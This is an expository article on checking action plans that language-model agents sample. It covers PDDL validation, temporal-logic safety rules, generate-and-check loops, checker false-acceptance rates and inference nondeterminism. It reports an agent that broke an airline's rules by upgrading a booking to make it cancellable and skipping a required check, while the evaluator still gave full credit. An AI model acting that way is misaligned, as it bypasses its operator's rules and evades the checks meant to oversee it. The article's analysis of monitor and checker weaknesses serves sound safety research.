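# Verifying plans that a language model samples: which assumptions of classical plan verification fail, and what replaces them

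## What classical plan verification checks and assumes

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known situation to a desired one. Plan verification takes an existing sequence and checks whether it would work and whether it would break a rule along the way. Researchers built the standard checking tools for planners in areas such as logistics, plant control and spacecraft operations, well before anyone used a language model to plan. Many programs that act on a user's behalf are now language-model agents, meaning that a language model chooses their actions. An agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to a different sequence next time, and checking one sequence may reveal little about the next.

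### States, actions and plans

A planner works on a model of the world. In the simplest models, a state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it adds to or removes from the state. The planner also needs an initial state and a goal, which is a condition on the final state. A plan is a finite sequence of actions written down before execution begins. A run, or trace, is one execution, consisting of the actions the agent took and the states or observations that followed.

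Most planners read these ingredients in a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott released in 1998. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) describes the version used in the 2002 International Planning Competition, which Fox and Long organised. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain model is the formal list of available actions with the preconditions and effects of each. The problem names the objects, lists every fact that holds at the start and states the goal, so one domain model can serve many problems. In one of Fox and Long's examples, the only action is drive. A vehicle can drive from one city to another if it is in the first city, can use a road to the second and has fuel left. Afterwards it is in the second city and its fuel is one level lower.

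Now take an agent whose user wants it to delete old customer records from a database and send a report. It has four actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts it adds | Facts it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| log in | none | logged-in | none |
| back up | logged-in | backed-up | none |
| delete | logged-in, records-present | deleted | records-present |
| report | logged-in | reported | none |

At the start, the only fact is *records-present*. The goal is "records deleted and report sent", so in the model the final state must contain *deleted* and *reported*. The user's employer also has a safety rule that forbids deletion before a backup. A safety rule is a condition on runs that, once broken, stays broken, so making a backup an hour after the deletion does not undo the breach.

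### Validation by simulation

A plan validator is a program that takes a domain model, an initial state, a goal and a candidate plan, and checks whether the plan solves the problem. Most planning competitions have used VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox presented in *VAL* (2004). It checks plans like the ones here by simulating their execution.

The simulation begins in the initial state. The validator takes the first action and checks that the current state satisfies every precondition. If one fails, it stops and rejects the plan. Otherwise it computes the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a:

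s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

Here Del(a) is the set of facts that the action removes and Add(a) is the set that it adds. All other facts stay the same. The validator then checks the second action against s′ and continues in the same way to the end of the plan, where it checks whether the final state satisfies the goal. Fox and Long define a plan as executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and as valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal.

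For the plan "log in, back up, delete, report" the simulation goes as follows.

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | records-present |
| log in | none | records-present, logged-in |
| back up | hold | records-present, logged-in, backed-up |
| delete | hold | logged-in, backed-up, deleted |
| report | hold | logged-in, backed-up, deleted, reported |

The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. If the plan had omitted the login step, the simulation would have stopped at the first action. According to *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on planning in open-ended environments, a VAL-style validator then returns an error trace that gives the position of the failing action, the missing facts and the unmet goals. For "back up, delete, report", the trace would give action 1, *logged-in* and both goals.

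Checking a plan takes little computation. The validator visits each action once and looks up a handful of facts for it, so the work grows roughly in proportion to the plan's length. Finding a plan is much harder. Four actions allow just over a million sequences of ten steps, and a planner may have to search through many of them, while the validator checks only one. Fox and Long call validation tractable for propositional PDDL, in which facts are simply true or false, because plans are finite and a program can simulate them. This mattered to them in practice because they had about 5,000 plans to check after the 2002 competition.

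Checking a plan takes more computation when the model contains quantities that change continuously, such as the temperature of water in a pan. If a condition must hold throughout the heating, the validator may need to solve polynomials to check that it holds at every instant. The validator also has to accept numbers within some tolerance, because computers store them with finite precision. The database example has none of these complications.

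A validator's verdict is useful only to the extent that people agree on what counts as a valid plan. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, call PDDL2.1's agreed semantics a cornerstone of the planning competition's success, and this agreement made an automatic validator possible. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give the usual reason for trusting a validator, that it should be much simpler than the planner whose output it checks, and so easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes.

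They also point out that that reason weakens when richer planning languages need complicated validators, and when parts of PDDL allow more than one reading. To address this, they defined the meaning of temporal plans in Isabelle/HOL, a program for developing and checking mathematical proofs, and proved there that their own validator implements that definition. The proof does not cover whether the domain model accurately describes a particular database.

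### A valid plan that breaks the rule

The plan "log in, delete, report" leaves out the backup. Its first action adds *logged-in*, after which both preconditions of the delete action hold. The report action's one precondition also holds when that action is reached. The final state is *logged-in, deleted, reported*, which satisfies the goal, so the validator accepts the plan.

The validator was right to accept the plan without a backup. Neither the preconditions nor the goal mentions a backup, so the validator did not check the employer's rule. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), which uses VAL to check plans against reference PDDL files, lists two grounds for an error, neither of which applies to this plan: an action whose preconditions fail, and a final state that does not satisfy the goal.

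Adding *backed-up* to the goal does not ensure that the backup happens before the deletion, because a goal concerns only the final state. The sequence "log in, delete, back up, report" would pass, even though the old records were already deleted when the backup was made.

Adding *backed-up* to the preconditions of the delete action is a reasonable fix for a rule this simple. The validator would now reject "log in, delete, report" at its second action. But the change also alters how the model describes the world. A precondition describes what is possible, and a real database will delete records whether or not a copy exists. Fox and Long follow McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", meaning that the language should describe the physical properties of the world and leave out hints on how to search for a plan. A company rule is neither a physical property nor really a search hint. If the model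 treats the rule as physics, a rejection doesn't show whether the plan was impossible or only forbidden.

The alternative is to state the rule separately, as a condition on the whole sequence of states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for such conditions. It adds operators over time to ordinary logic: G p means that p holds in every state from now on, F p that p holds now or in some later state, X p that p holds in the next state, and p U q that q holds at some point and p holds in every state until then. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce safety for language-model agents, give the example G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access), which forbids access to data in any state where the agent has not authenticated. The backup rule comes out as:

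(¬deleted U backed-up) ∨ G ¬deleted

In words, either the records stay undeleted until a backup exists, or they are never deleted. The second condition is needed because the first alone would reject an agent that never makes a backup and never deletes anything, even though that agent has broken no rule. In the plan with the backup, *backed-up* becomes true one state before *deleted*, so the formula holds. In the plan without it, *deleted* becomes true but *backed-up* never does, so both conditions fail. The sequence that backs up after deleting fails too. Since a plan is finite, Dantas and colleagues use the variant of LTL for finite traces, which evaluates the operators only up to the last state.

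A shorter formula, G(deleted ⇒ backed-up), gives the same verdicts in this model because none of the four actions can destroy a backup. If one could, the formulas would no longer be equivalent, because only the shorter one forbids losing the backup after the deletion. It is unclear from the employer's sentence which of the two the employer wants.

A later version of PDDL, PDDL3, added a way to state conditions on the states between start and goal. King's College London's page *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* lists PDDL3 among the versions VAL supports. VAL can check such a condition only if someone has written it down.

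Model checking tests a formula against every path through a model of the system, whereas simulating a plan tests the formula on that plan only. The model, called a Kripke structure, consists of the possible states, the initial ones, the transitions between them and the facts true in each. The database example has nine reachable states: the initial one and, after logging in, the eight combinations of *backed-up*, *deleted* and *reported*. Two of the nine contain *deleted* without *backed-up*. A model checker would find one of them and return the path "log in, delete" as a counterexample, regardless of which plan was proposed. For LTL formulas in general, tools such as SPIN and NuSMV build an automaton for the sequences that violate the formula, combine it with the model and search for a path that fits both. The drawback is the size of the model, since each additional true-or-false fact can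 double the number of states.

### How a language model produces a plan

A validator can check a plan without information about where it came from, but how a language model generates the plan affects what we can conclude from the verdict.

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 100,000 tokens, according to Dantas and colleagues) and converts the scores into probabilities. The program around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it.

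A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability spreads over the candidates. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the agent has just logged in, and each action is a single token, which keeps the arithmetic simple. The model gives "back up" a score of 2, "delete" a score of 1 and "report" a score of 0. These scores are invented, but the rest follows from the formula.

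| Next action | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| back up | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| delete | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| report | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At temperature 1, this agent would go straight from logging in to deleting in about a quarter of its draws. Lowering the temperature makes this rarer, but it remains possible at any temperature above zero. As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1, and in practice a temperature of zero means always picking that token. Whether real systems then repeat themselves exactly is an empirical question. If the model scored "delete" above "back up", lowering the temperature would make the violation more likely.

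Developers use these draws in two ways. In the first, the model writes the complete plan before execution starts. Developers can then store this plan, called a frozen plan, and have a program execute it unchanged. A validator can check it like any other plan.

In the second, the agent observes the current situation, asks the model for one action, carries it out, observes the result and asks again. Dantas and colleagues say that most real deployments work this way. In ReAct, a well-known example, the model writes a thought before each action and receives an observation after it. Such a closed-loop agent has a policy, which is a rule that gives the next action, or a probability for each possible next action, based on the situation or the history so far. It may not have a finished plan until the run ends.

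The difference matters when a step fails, for example when the backup tool returns the message "disk full". A program that executes the frozen plan without checking the message moves on to the next step, the deletion. A closed-loop agent has the message in its history when the model computes the next set of probabilities. The agent might then free some space or ask the user what to do, but it might still delete the records.

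### The objection from sampling

Dantas and colleagues argue that people should state safety properties for language model agents in terms of probability, because the same prompt can produce different action sequences across runs. One example is "the agent violates the policy with probability less than ε", where ε is a small number that the people responsible choose. They call deterministic specifications "a mismatch" for language models, whose randomness "breaks classical assumptions". Formal methods already has Markov chains and probabilistic logics for stating and computing such probabilities.

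The argument appears in a systematic review of work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying or enforcing the safety of agents' plans. A search of six databases between 20 and 29 May 2026 found 71 unique records. Screening titles and abstracts excluded 24 of these, and reading the full texts excluded another 9, which left 38 studies. The review graded the evidence for nine principal claims on GRADE, a scale from clinical medicine. Seven claims received the lowest grade, Very Low, and the other two received Moderate.

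One reviewer did the original screening. In September 2026, three of the authors screened the 37 records from a repeated search and agreed well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). All three judged that the review had missed eleven relevant records and included three irrelevant studies.

These weaknesses affect the survey's statistics, such as its count of methods, more than its thesis. Sampled plans can vary because of how sampling works, and the probabilistic thesis is not among the nine claims the survey grades. Of the 38 studies, 13 rest on temporal logic and only one on probabilistic methods, which the survey describes as a gap given how random the agents are. At least one missing record, a system called AgentGuard, also uses probabilistic model checking, so the true imbalance is probably a little smaller, though still large.

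The survey defines the task as checking whether one plan π satisfies one property φ, but its thesis is about an agent and everything it might do. Trusting the agent because its plan passed the check requires several separate assumptions, and the phrase "classical assumptions" doesn't specify which of them randomness is supposed to break.

### Five assumptions behind the verdict

Textbooks also list assumptions, mostly about the model. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) lists a finite set of states, an initial state that the planner knows completely, deterministic actions, and a world that is fully observable and does not change by itself. Anyone who acts on a validator's verdict needs some of these assumptions and a few more about the agent and the checker. For the database agent, there are five in total.

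1. The plan that the validator checked is the plan that runs, now and next time. *SmartPM* (2018), a thesis on processes that adapt while they run, describes classical domains as ones in which a planner can compute plans in advance and then apply them unconditionally. An employer who approves "log in, back up, delete, report" on Monday, and lets the agent handle the same request unsupervised on Friday, is counting on the same four actions in the same order.

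2. Execution follows the plan. The agent takes every action in the approved sequence, skips none and slips in no others. This can fail even when the text of the plan never changes: an agent might list a backup in its plan and then call the delete tool first.

3. Actions come from a finite list with known effects. Fox and Long kept numbers out of the arguments of actions partly because many planners write out every possible action before they start, which they can do only if the list is finite. The decision ruled out some natural actions, such as flying at an altitude of the planner's choice, unless the model allows only finitely many altitudes. For the database agent, the assumption is that the table of four actions is complete and that its entries are true.

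4. Each action has one outcome. *Back up* always leaves a backup, and *delete* removes the old records and nothing else. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (1999) spells out the consequence: the agent can predict the state perfectly at every stage of execution, so it makes no difference whether it can observe that state. This is also why Fox and Long can say that an executable plan produces a unique trace. Planners that give the assumption up have other options, among them conditional plans, which contain sensing actions and a different branch for each thing the agent might find.

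5. The checker is correct and repeatable. When it accepts a plan, the plan really does satisfy the goal and the stated rules in the model, and a second check of the same plan against the same model gives the same answer. Abdulaziz and Koller's proof is an attempt to secure the first part of this for one validator. The error that matters most for safety is a false acceptance, in which the checker passes a plan that is in fact invalid or unsafe.

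## Checking a sampled plan before it runs

The simplest reply to the objection from sampling is to execute a frozen plan. Sampling ends before the validator starts, so the validator receives four fixed lines of text, which a planner or an employee could also have written.

### What the verdict on a frozen plan supports

The reply rests on four premises.

1. A validator computes its verdict from the plan, the domain model, the initial state, the goal and any rules that someone has stated. The plan's origin is not an input.
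2. A frozen plan is a finite sequence of actions from the domain model, just as a planner's plan is.
3. The program executes exactly the stored sequence.
4. The domain model and the initial state match the real database closely enough that each action does what the model predicts.

A correct validator is as reliable on a sampled plan as on a planner's, provided that it does not take the plan's origin as an input and that the plan is frozen and has the usual form. If the program also executes the plan exactly and the domain model is accurate, a plan that passes will reach the goal and keep the rule when it runs. Randomness therefore does not make classical verification useless for language models.

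Exact execution is easy, since a short program can call the tools in the stored order. An accurate domain model is harder to get. In the table of four actions, *back up* always leaves a backup, but in practice it won't if the disk is full. The database may also change between the check and the run, for instance if the login session expires overnight. Validating again just before execution shortens that interval and takes little extra work. A full disk or an expired session would also spoil a plan made by a planner, so sampling causes neither problem.

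The verdict on a sampled plan applies only to that plan. At temperature 1, the agent in the earlier example went straight from logging in to deleting in about a quarter of its sampled plans, so checking a single plan will miss that problem about three times in four.

The employer can either reuse the approved plan, which works only while the requests are the same, or have a validator check each new plan before it runs. If the validator is correct, the model of the environment is accurate, and plans are executed exactly as written, then no executed plan breaks the rule, however often the agent proposes one that would. The sampling distribution affects only how many proposals the validator rejects.

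### The generate-and-check loop

When the validator rejects a plan, the program can send the error message back to the language model, ask for another plan and check that one too. Planning researchers call this loop LLM-Modulo, the name Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues gave it in 2024. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of critics that check the plan and send feedback to the language model for another attempt. The program accepts only plans that the critics approve.

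Lee and colleagues built a loop of this kind for people without training in formal logic. In one scenario, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. GPT-4 writes a plan. It also extracts the rules from the user's request and translates the plan and the rules into formal language, so a mistranslation can make the check wrong. The user sees each rule in ordinary English and confirms or corrects it. A model checker then tests the plan against the rules and reports any rules the plan breaks. The language model gets three attempts in all, after which the user can change the rules and start again.

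VeriPlan also gives each rule a slider for strictness. At 100%, the program rejects any plan that breaks the rule. Below that, the program checks the plan against a random sample of the rules, in which softer rules are less likely to appear. This makes sense for a preference about when to play tennis, but two checks of the same plan can return different lists of broken rules, so the assumption of a repeatable checker fails by design. An employer would need to keep the backup rule at 100%.

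The evaluation was a user study in which 12 participants each tried the full system and three reduced versions. Participants rated the full system's output higher than a bare language model's (p = 0.0013) and found the system more useful and satisfying. Ease of use did not differ significantly. These ratings measure perceived quality, and the study did not measure how many accepted plans were correct, the figure a safety case would need.

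### Plans with branches

A flat sequence of actions can't specify a different next step if a tool call returns "disk full". *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lets the language model write a plan with branches, in which the result of one tool call determines the next. For the database, such a plan could make the backup, delete the records only if the backup tool reported success, and otherwise stop and tell the user. The plan is still finite and complete before execution, but it no longer requires each action to have only one outcome.

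Each tool has a contract that states the conditions its inputs must meet and the conditions its output will meet. Rules are formulas about the sequence of calls. One airline rule requires every cancellation of a reservation to come after a check that the customer has not flown any of that reservation's flights. The backup rule has the same form and requires a backup call on the same database to return "success" before every deletion.

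Soteria passes the plan to Dafny, a program verifier, which attempts three proofs:

- every tool call satisfies its contract's input condition,
- the plan can never get stuck at an intermediate step,
- every path through the plan obeys every rule.

To check the rules, the encoding logs each call along each path, with its step number, inputs and result. Dafny has to prove that the log satisfies the rule at every end point of the plan. A plan that deletes without checking the backup tool's result would fail, because on one of its paths the log contains a deletion but no successful backup. The planner receives the failed condition and tries again, up to eight times in the main experiments. The proofs assume that the tool contracts are true. Soteria rejects any plan with a loop.

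He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in retail and 43 in long tool-calling jobs such as file management. Soteria's runs contained no rule violations, while the four alternatives avoided violations in at most 93% of tasks for any combination of model and benchmark. Soteria also completed more tasks without a violation in every combination. With Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, it completed 90.4% without a violation, against 46.5% for the best alternative. The smallest gain was with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the tool-calling jobs, where it completed four of the 43 tasks instead of two.

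The count of zero violations is weaker evidence than it appears, because Soteria's monitor blocks forbidden calls during execution and the experiment counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. He et al. also corrected some badly encoded rules and added missing ones while they audited the results. The result therefore confirms that the monitor enforced the written rules, but it doesn't show whether those rules capture everything the airline wanted.

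In a separate experiment on the 50 airline tasks, He and colleagues added one component at a time, which gives more evidence about checking plans in advance.

| Components | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 13 | 27 |
| Verification added | 10 | 24 |
| Reusable sub-plans added | 12 | 22 |
| Monitor during execution added | 0 | 0 |

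Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model, probably because execution did not follow the plan. Soteria shows the verified plan to a language model as guidance, but the model can still make other tool calls. Plans that failed verification can't explain many of the remaining violations. With GPT-5.4-mini, the full system verified 65 of 68 plans within the retry limit, whereas without the monitor a fifth of the tasks contained a violation. The main experiments did not use Soteria's strict mode, which permits only the calls in the verified plan and would make the third premise of the frozen-plan argument true.

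Soteria's gain in completed tasks is also less certain than the main results suggest, because those results come from one attempt per task. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria completed 60% without a violation, and AgentSpec, a tool that enforces rules during execution, completed 50%. When He and colleagues repeated this comparison five times, with three planning retries for Soteria instead of eight, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

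### How many rounds the loop takes

If the checker accepts exactly the valid plans, and each sample is valid with the same probability v, independently of the others, the loop needs 1/v samples on average. The chance that k samples contain no valid plan is (1 − v)ᵏ. With v = 10%, the average is ten samples, but there is a 12% chance that twenty samples are all invalid, and it takes 44 samples to bring that chance below 1%. Success rates near 10% have occurred in practice. Lee and colleagues cite a measurement in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved 12% of planning tasks on average.

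*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to a software verification loop with four stages. A language model has to write code, get it to compile, supply loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop in the code repeats) and pass a solver's attempt at the final proof. In each round, the current stage succeeds with probability δ or is repeated. One stage takes 1/δ rounds on average, so four take 4/δ, which is eight rounds for δ = 0.5 and about thirteen for δ = 0.3.

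Under these assumptions 4/δ is the exact average, although the paper mostly calls it an upper bound. The paper's formula for long waits is more of a problem. The formula gives α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant, as an upper limit on the chance of needing more than k rounds, and the paper recommends using it to set timeouts. No constant can make this limit hold for every k, because the loop is still unfinished after k rounds if three or fewer of them succeeded, and the number of ways to place three successes among k rounds grows roughly as k³. For δ = 0.5, the paper's definition of α gives 8 with the largest row sum as the matrix norm. An engineer would then conclude that ten rounds are enough in 99% of cases, but the loop would need more than ten rounds 17% of the time.

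The paper supports the average with 90,000 trials, whose results match 4/δ to within 1%. In each trial, a program added up four waiting times drawn from the distribution that the formula assumes, without running a language model or a verifier. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but cannot test the premise that δ stays constant. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge that validation on real systems is still needed.

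That premise is doubtful. The paper lists values of δ between 0.36 and 0.88 from earlier experiments as realistic, but many of these are the shares of different problems that a system solved at the first attempt. A system that proves 48% of theorems at the first attempt does not necessarily have a 48% chance on each new attempt at the same theorem. Suppose half the tasks have δ = 0.9 and half have δ = 0.1. The formula predicts eight rounds for the average δ of 0.5, but the true average is about 22, because the hard tasks take 40 rounds each on average. If the model can never solve some of the tasks, the loop never ends on those.

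In Soteria's planning results, 23.3% of plans from a version without reusable sub-plans passed verification at the first attempt. If every attempt had that chance, about 88% would have passed within eight attempts. Only 38 of 60 (63%) did. The sample is small and the first-attempt rate is uncertain, but the shortfall fits He and colleagues' observation that rule failures persisted from one attempt to the next because they required a redesign of the plan. A developer would do better to measure how many tasks remain unsolved after each round than to estimate one δ and extrapolate.

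### When the checker accepts bad plans

So far the checker has been correct. Now let it accept a fraction f of the bad plans and, to keep things simple, all the valid ones. Out of all samples, a share v is valid and accepted, and a share (1 − v)f is bad and accepted. The share of bad plans among the accepted ones is therefore:

(1 − v)f / (v + (1 − v)f)

With a false-acceptance rate of 5%, 1,000 samples give the following.

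| | 10% of samples valid | 50% of samples valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans, all accepted | 100 | 500 |
| Bad plans | 900 | 500 |
| Bad plans accepted | 45 | 25 |
| All accepted plans | 145 | 525 |
| Bad share of accepted plans | 31% | 4.8% |

The checker has the same error rates in both columns, but a larger share of the plans it accepts are bad in the left column because it receives more bad plans for every valid one. Reducing that share to 1% would require lowering the false-acceptance rate from 5% to about 0.1%.

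A correct planner produces only valid plans, so a mistake in the validator rarely has consequences. When plans are sampled from a language model that is usually wrong, the validator has to do all the filtering. Each of its weaknesses can then do much more harm, even though sampling doesn't make it less accurate.

Soteria's test results show similar numbers, but for finished runs instead of plans. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini without any safeguards completed 24 of 50 according to the benchmark's evaluator. Seven of those 24 runs, or 29%, broke at least one of the airline's rules. In one of them, a user wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled both without checking whether the user had already flown part of the trip. The evaluator gave full credit because the database ended in the expected state. The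 plan "log in, delete, report" passes the validator for the same reason.

### Why more samples do not help

One might hope to fix this by sampling more plans. The loop stops at the first plan that the checker accepts, and more samples only make it more likely that the loop gets that far. They don't change what an accepted plan is likely to be. Each draw produces an accepted valid plan with probability v and an accepted bad one with probability (1 − v)f, and these stay in the same proportion however many rejections came before. For v = 10% and f = 5%, the possible outcomes are:

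| Samples allowed | No plan accepted | Valid plan accepted | Bad plan accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5% | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 45.7% | 37.5% | 16.9% |
| 10 | 20.9% | 54.6% | 24.6% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 66.0% | 29.7% |

In every row, 31% of the accepted plans are bad. If a rejection only wastes time but a bad plan destroys records, the agent becomes more dangerous as the developer allows more samples, because the share of cases in which it executes a bad plan rises from 4.5% to 30%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made the general argument in 2024 about language models that rewrite code until it passes a set of tests. Tests miss some faulty programs, so more samples cannot raise accuracy above a certain limit.

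Checking the same plan with a second validator lowers the share of accepted plans that are bad from 31% to about 2%, if each validator accepts 5% of bad plans and their mistakes are independent, because both then accept only 0.25% of bad plans. But independence is a strong assumption. Running the same validator twice gains nothing, and two validators that use the same incomplete domain model will pass the same bad plans.

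An average of 5% can also hide a kind of fault that the validator always misses. The validator in the database example rejects every plan that omits the login, but without the backup rule, it accepts every plan whose only fault is omitting the backup. Error messages can make this worse because they help the language model repair only the faults that the validator detects. More plans then pass, but the bad plans that remain after several rounds are mostly ones that the validator can't catch.

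### Language models as plan checkers

Some developers use a second language model as the checker. It needs no domain model, and it may detect problems that no written rule covers, such as a step that pours water into a closed container. But it can't guarantee that the plans it accepts are valid, so developers need to measure how often it accepts invalid ones.

In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) had a language model review plans for household robots. Their program first translates the task into temporal logic. The language model then checks each action alongside a few neighbouring ones, and keeps, moves or removes it, or inserts a missing step before it. They compared the results with reference plans for the same tasks. When Claude reviewed plans by a small Llama model, the average number of ordering errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47, but the average number of missing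 actions fell only from 10.28 to 10.17. The database agent would need the larger improvement in missing actions, because its dangerous plan is the one with a missing action.

The temporal logic contributed little. Without it, ordering errors rose only to 9.80. It was extra input text for the language model, and no model checker used it to accept or reject the plan.

The scores also measure similarity to a reference plan rather than validity. If the reference is "log in, back up, delete, report", the plan "log in, report, back up, delete" is valid and safe, while "log in, delete, report" skips the backup and breaks the rule. Both plans share a longest common subsequence of three actions with the reference, so both score 0.75 for similarity. Grigorev and colleagues count ordering errors position by position, which gives the safe plan three errors and the unsafe plan two. The safe plan does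 better only on the count of missing actions.

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring a checker's errors. It uses 100 recordings of people doing household tasks in a simulator. One language model, the judge, flags actions that seem unnecessary or contradictory and identifies missing ones. A second model revises the sequence, and the two repeat this until the judge finds no more problems or five rounds have passed. Human annotators had marked the actual errors. Recall is the share of those errors that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were right.

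| Judge | Recall / precision, single pass | Recall / precision, repeated, same model revising |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% / 93% | 88% / 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% / 100% | 68% / 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% / 90% | 89% / 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% / 85% | 75% / 89% |

The paper's abstract reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision, but no judge achieved both. GPT o4-mini reached 90% recall with 80% precision when DeepSeek-R1 did the revising. As a judge, DeepSeek-R1 reached 100% precision but missed about a third of the errors.

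These figures are per action, while a false-acceptance rate is per plan. The judge accepts a bad plan if it misses every error in it, so for a plan with a single error, a recall of 89% means a false-acceptance rate of about 11%. At that rate, if 10% of samples are valid, the formula above implies that about half of the accepted plans are bad. Plans with several errors are easier to catch, unless the judge misses the errors for a common reason. The judges did have systematic weaknesses, such as a tendency to overlook the inefficiency of picking up an object long before using it. The conversion is only a rough guide, since the judges were evaluated on human demonstrations and many of the errors wasted time without doing harm.

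Hariharan and colleagues report that 96.5% of the sequences settled within three rounds. The first round settled 62% of the sequences, the second settled 71% of those still open, and the third settled 68% of the remainder. These rates are close to constant, as the 4/δ formula assumes. But a sequence counts as settled once the judge flags no more errors, so settled sequences may still contain errors that the judge missed.

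The judge's criterion poses a more serious safety problem. Hariharan and colleagues define the ideal plan as the shortest one that achieves the goal. For the goal "records deleted and report sent", that plan is "log in, delete, report". A judge that applied this definition faithfully would flag the backup as unnecessary and have it removed, unless the stated goal included the employer's rule.

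## Why the same request need not produce the same plan

A frozen plan stays the same every time a program executes it. If the agent makes a new plan for each request, the employer needs to know how much the plans vary and why. They can differ because of the random draw of tokens, rounding in the computer's arithmetic, a change of model, or different replies from the tools. Setting the temperature to zero removes only the random draw.

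### Random draws and seeds

For the database agent at temperature 1, the probability that two independent runs take the same action after the login is the sum of the squared probabilities of a backup, a deletion and a report:

0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² ≈ 0.51

About half of all pairs therefore differ by their second action. At a temperature of 0.5, 23% do.

A program computes the random-looking draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "back up" if the number is below 0.665, "delete" if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and "report" otherwise. With a seed that gives 0.5, the agent makes the backup every time, as long as the probabilities stay the same.

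The same request may produce different plans even with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, which developers commonly assume are enough for reproducible results. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes small shifts in token probabilities between repeated runs. If the boundary between two actions is at 0.665 and the seed gives a number very close to it, such a shift can change the planned action from a backup to a deletion.

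### Rounding at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the program needs no random numbers, but identical requests can still produce different text. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced the cause to how servers group requests.

Because computers round, the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model's scores come from very long sums, and the order of the additions can change.

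1. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as one batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. With a large batch, each core of the processor can add up all the numbers for one request. With a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split one request's sum among several cores and then combine the parts.
3. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, which slightly changes the tokens' scores.
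4. If the two best tokens have almost the same score, the change can reverse their order, and the program picks the other token.

Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations a language model uses to produce text normally combine numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size. The popular explanation that outputs vary because the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish in an unpredictable order is therefore incomplete. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result each time. A server that received the same requests from all its users would produce the same outputs, but each user controls only one of those requests. Later work, including *The Token Not Taken* (2026) and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), gives the same explanation.

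To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Because so few split off there, most of the 80 different answers must have diverged later.

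The laboratory then rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. The fix works only while the hardware and software stay the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists GPU models, driver versions and library updates as further causes of numerical differences, even with fixed seeds.

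Rounding errors would be far too small to matter for the database agent, because its scores were 2 for "back up" and 1 for "delete". But near-ties between scores are common in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, with the models always picking the top token. With 16-bit numbers, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9%, and the length of a response varied by up to 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, the variation in accuracy almost disappeared, which is good evidence that rounding caused it.

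### Changed models and changed replies

A provider can also replace the model behind a service. *Beyond Reproducibility* mentions a method that compares new outputs with old ones to detect when a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Rounding differences make this harder, because they can change the output even when the model is the same.

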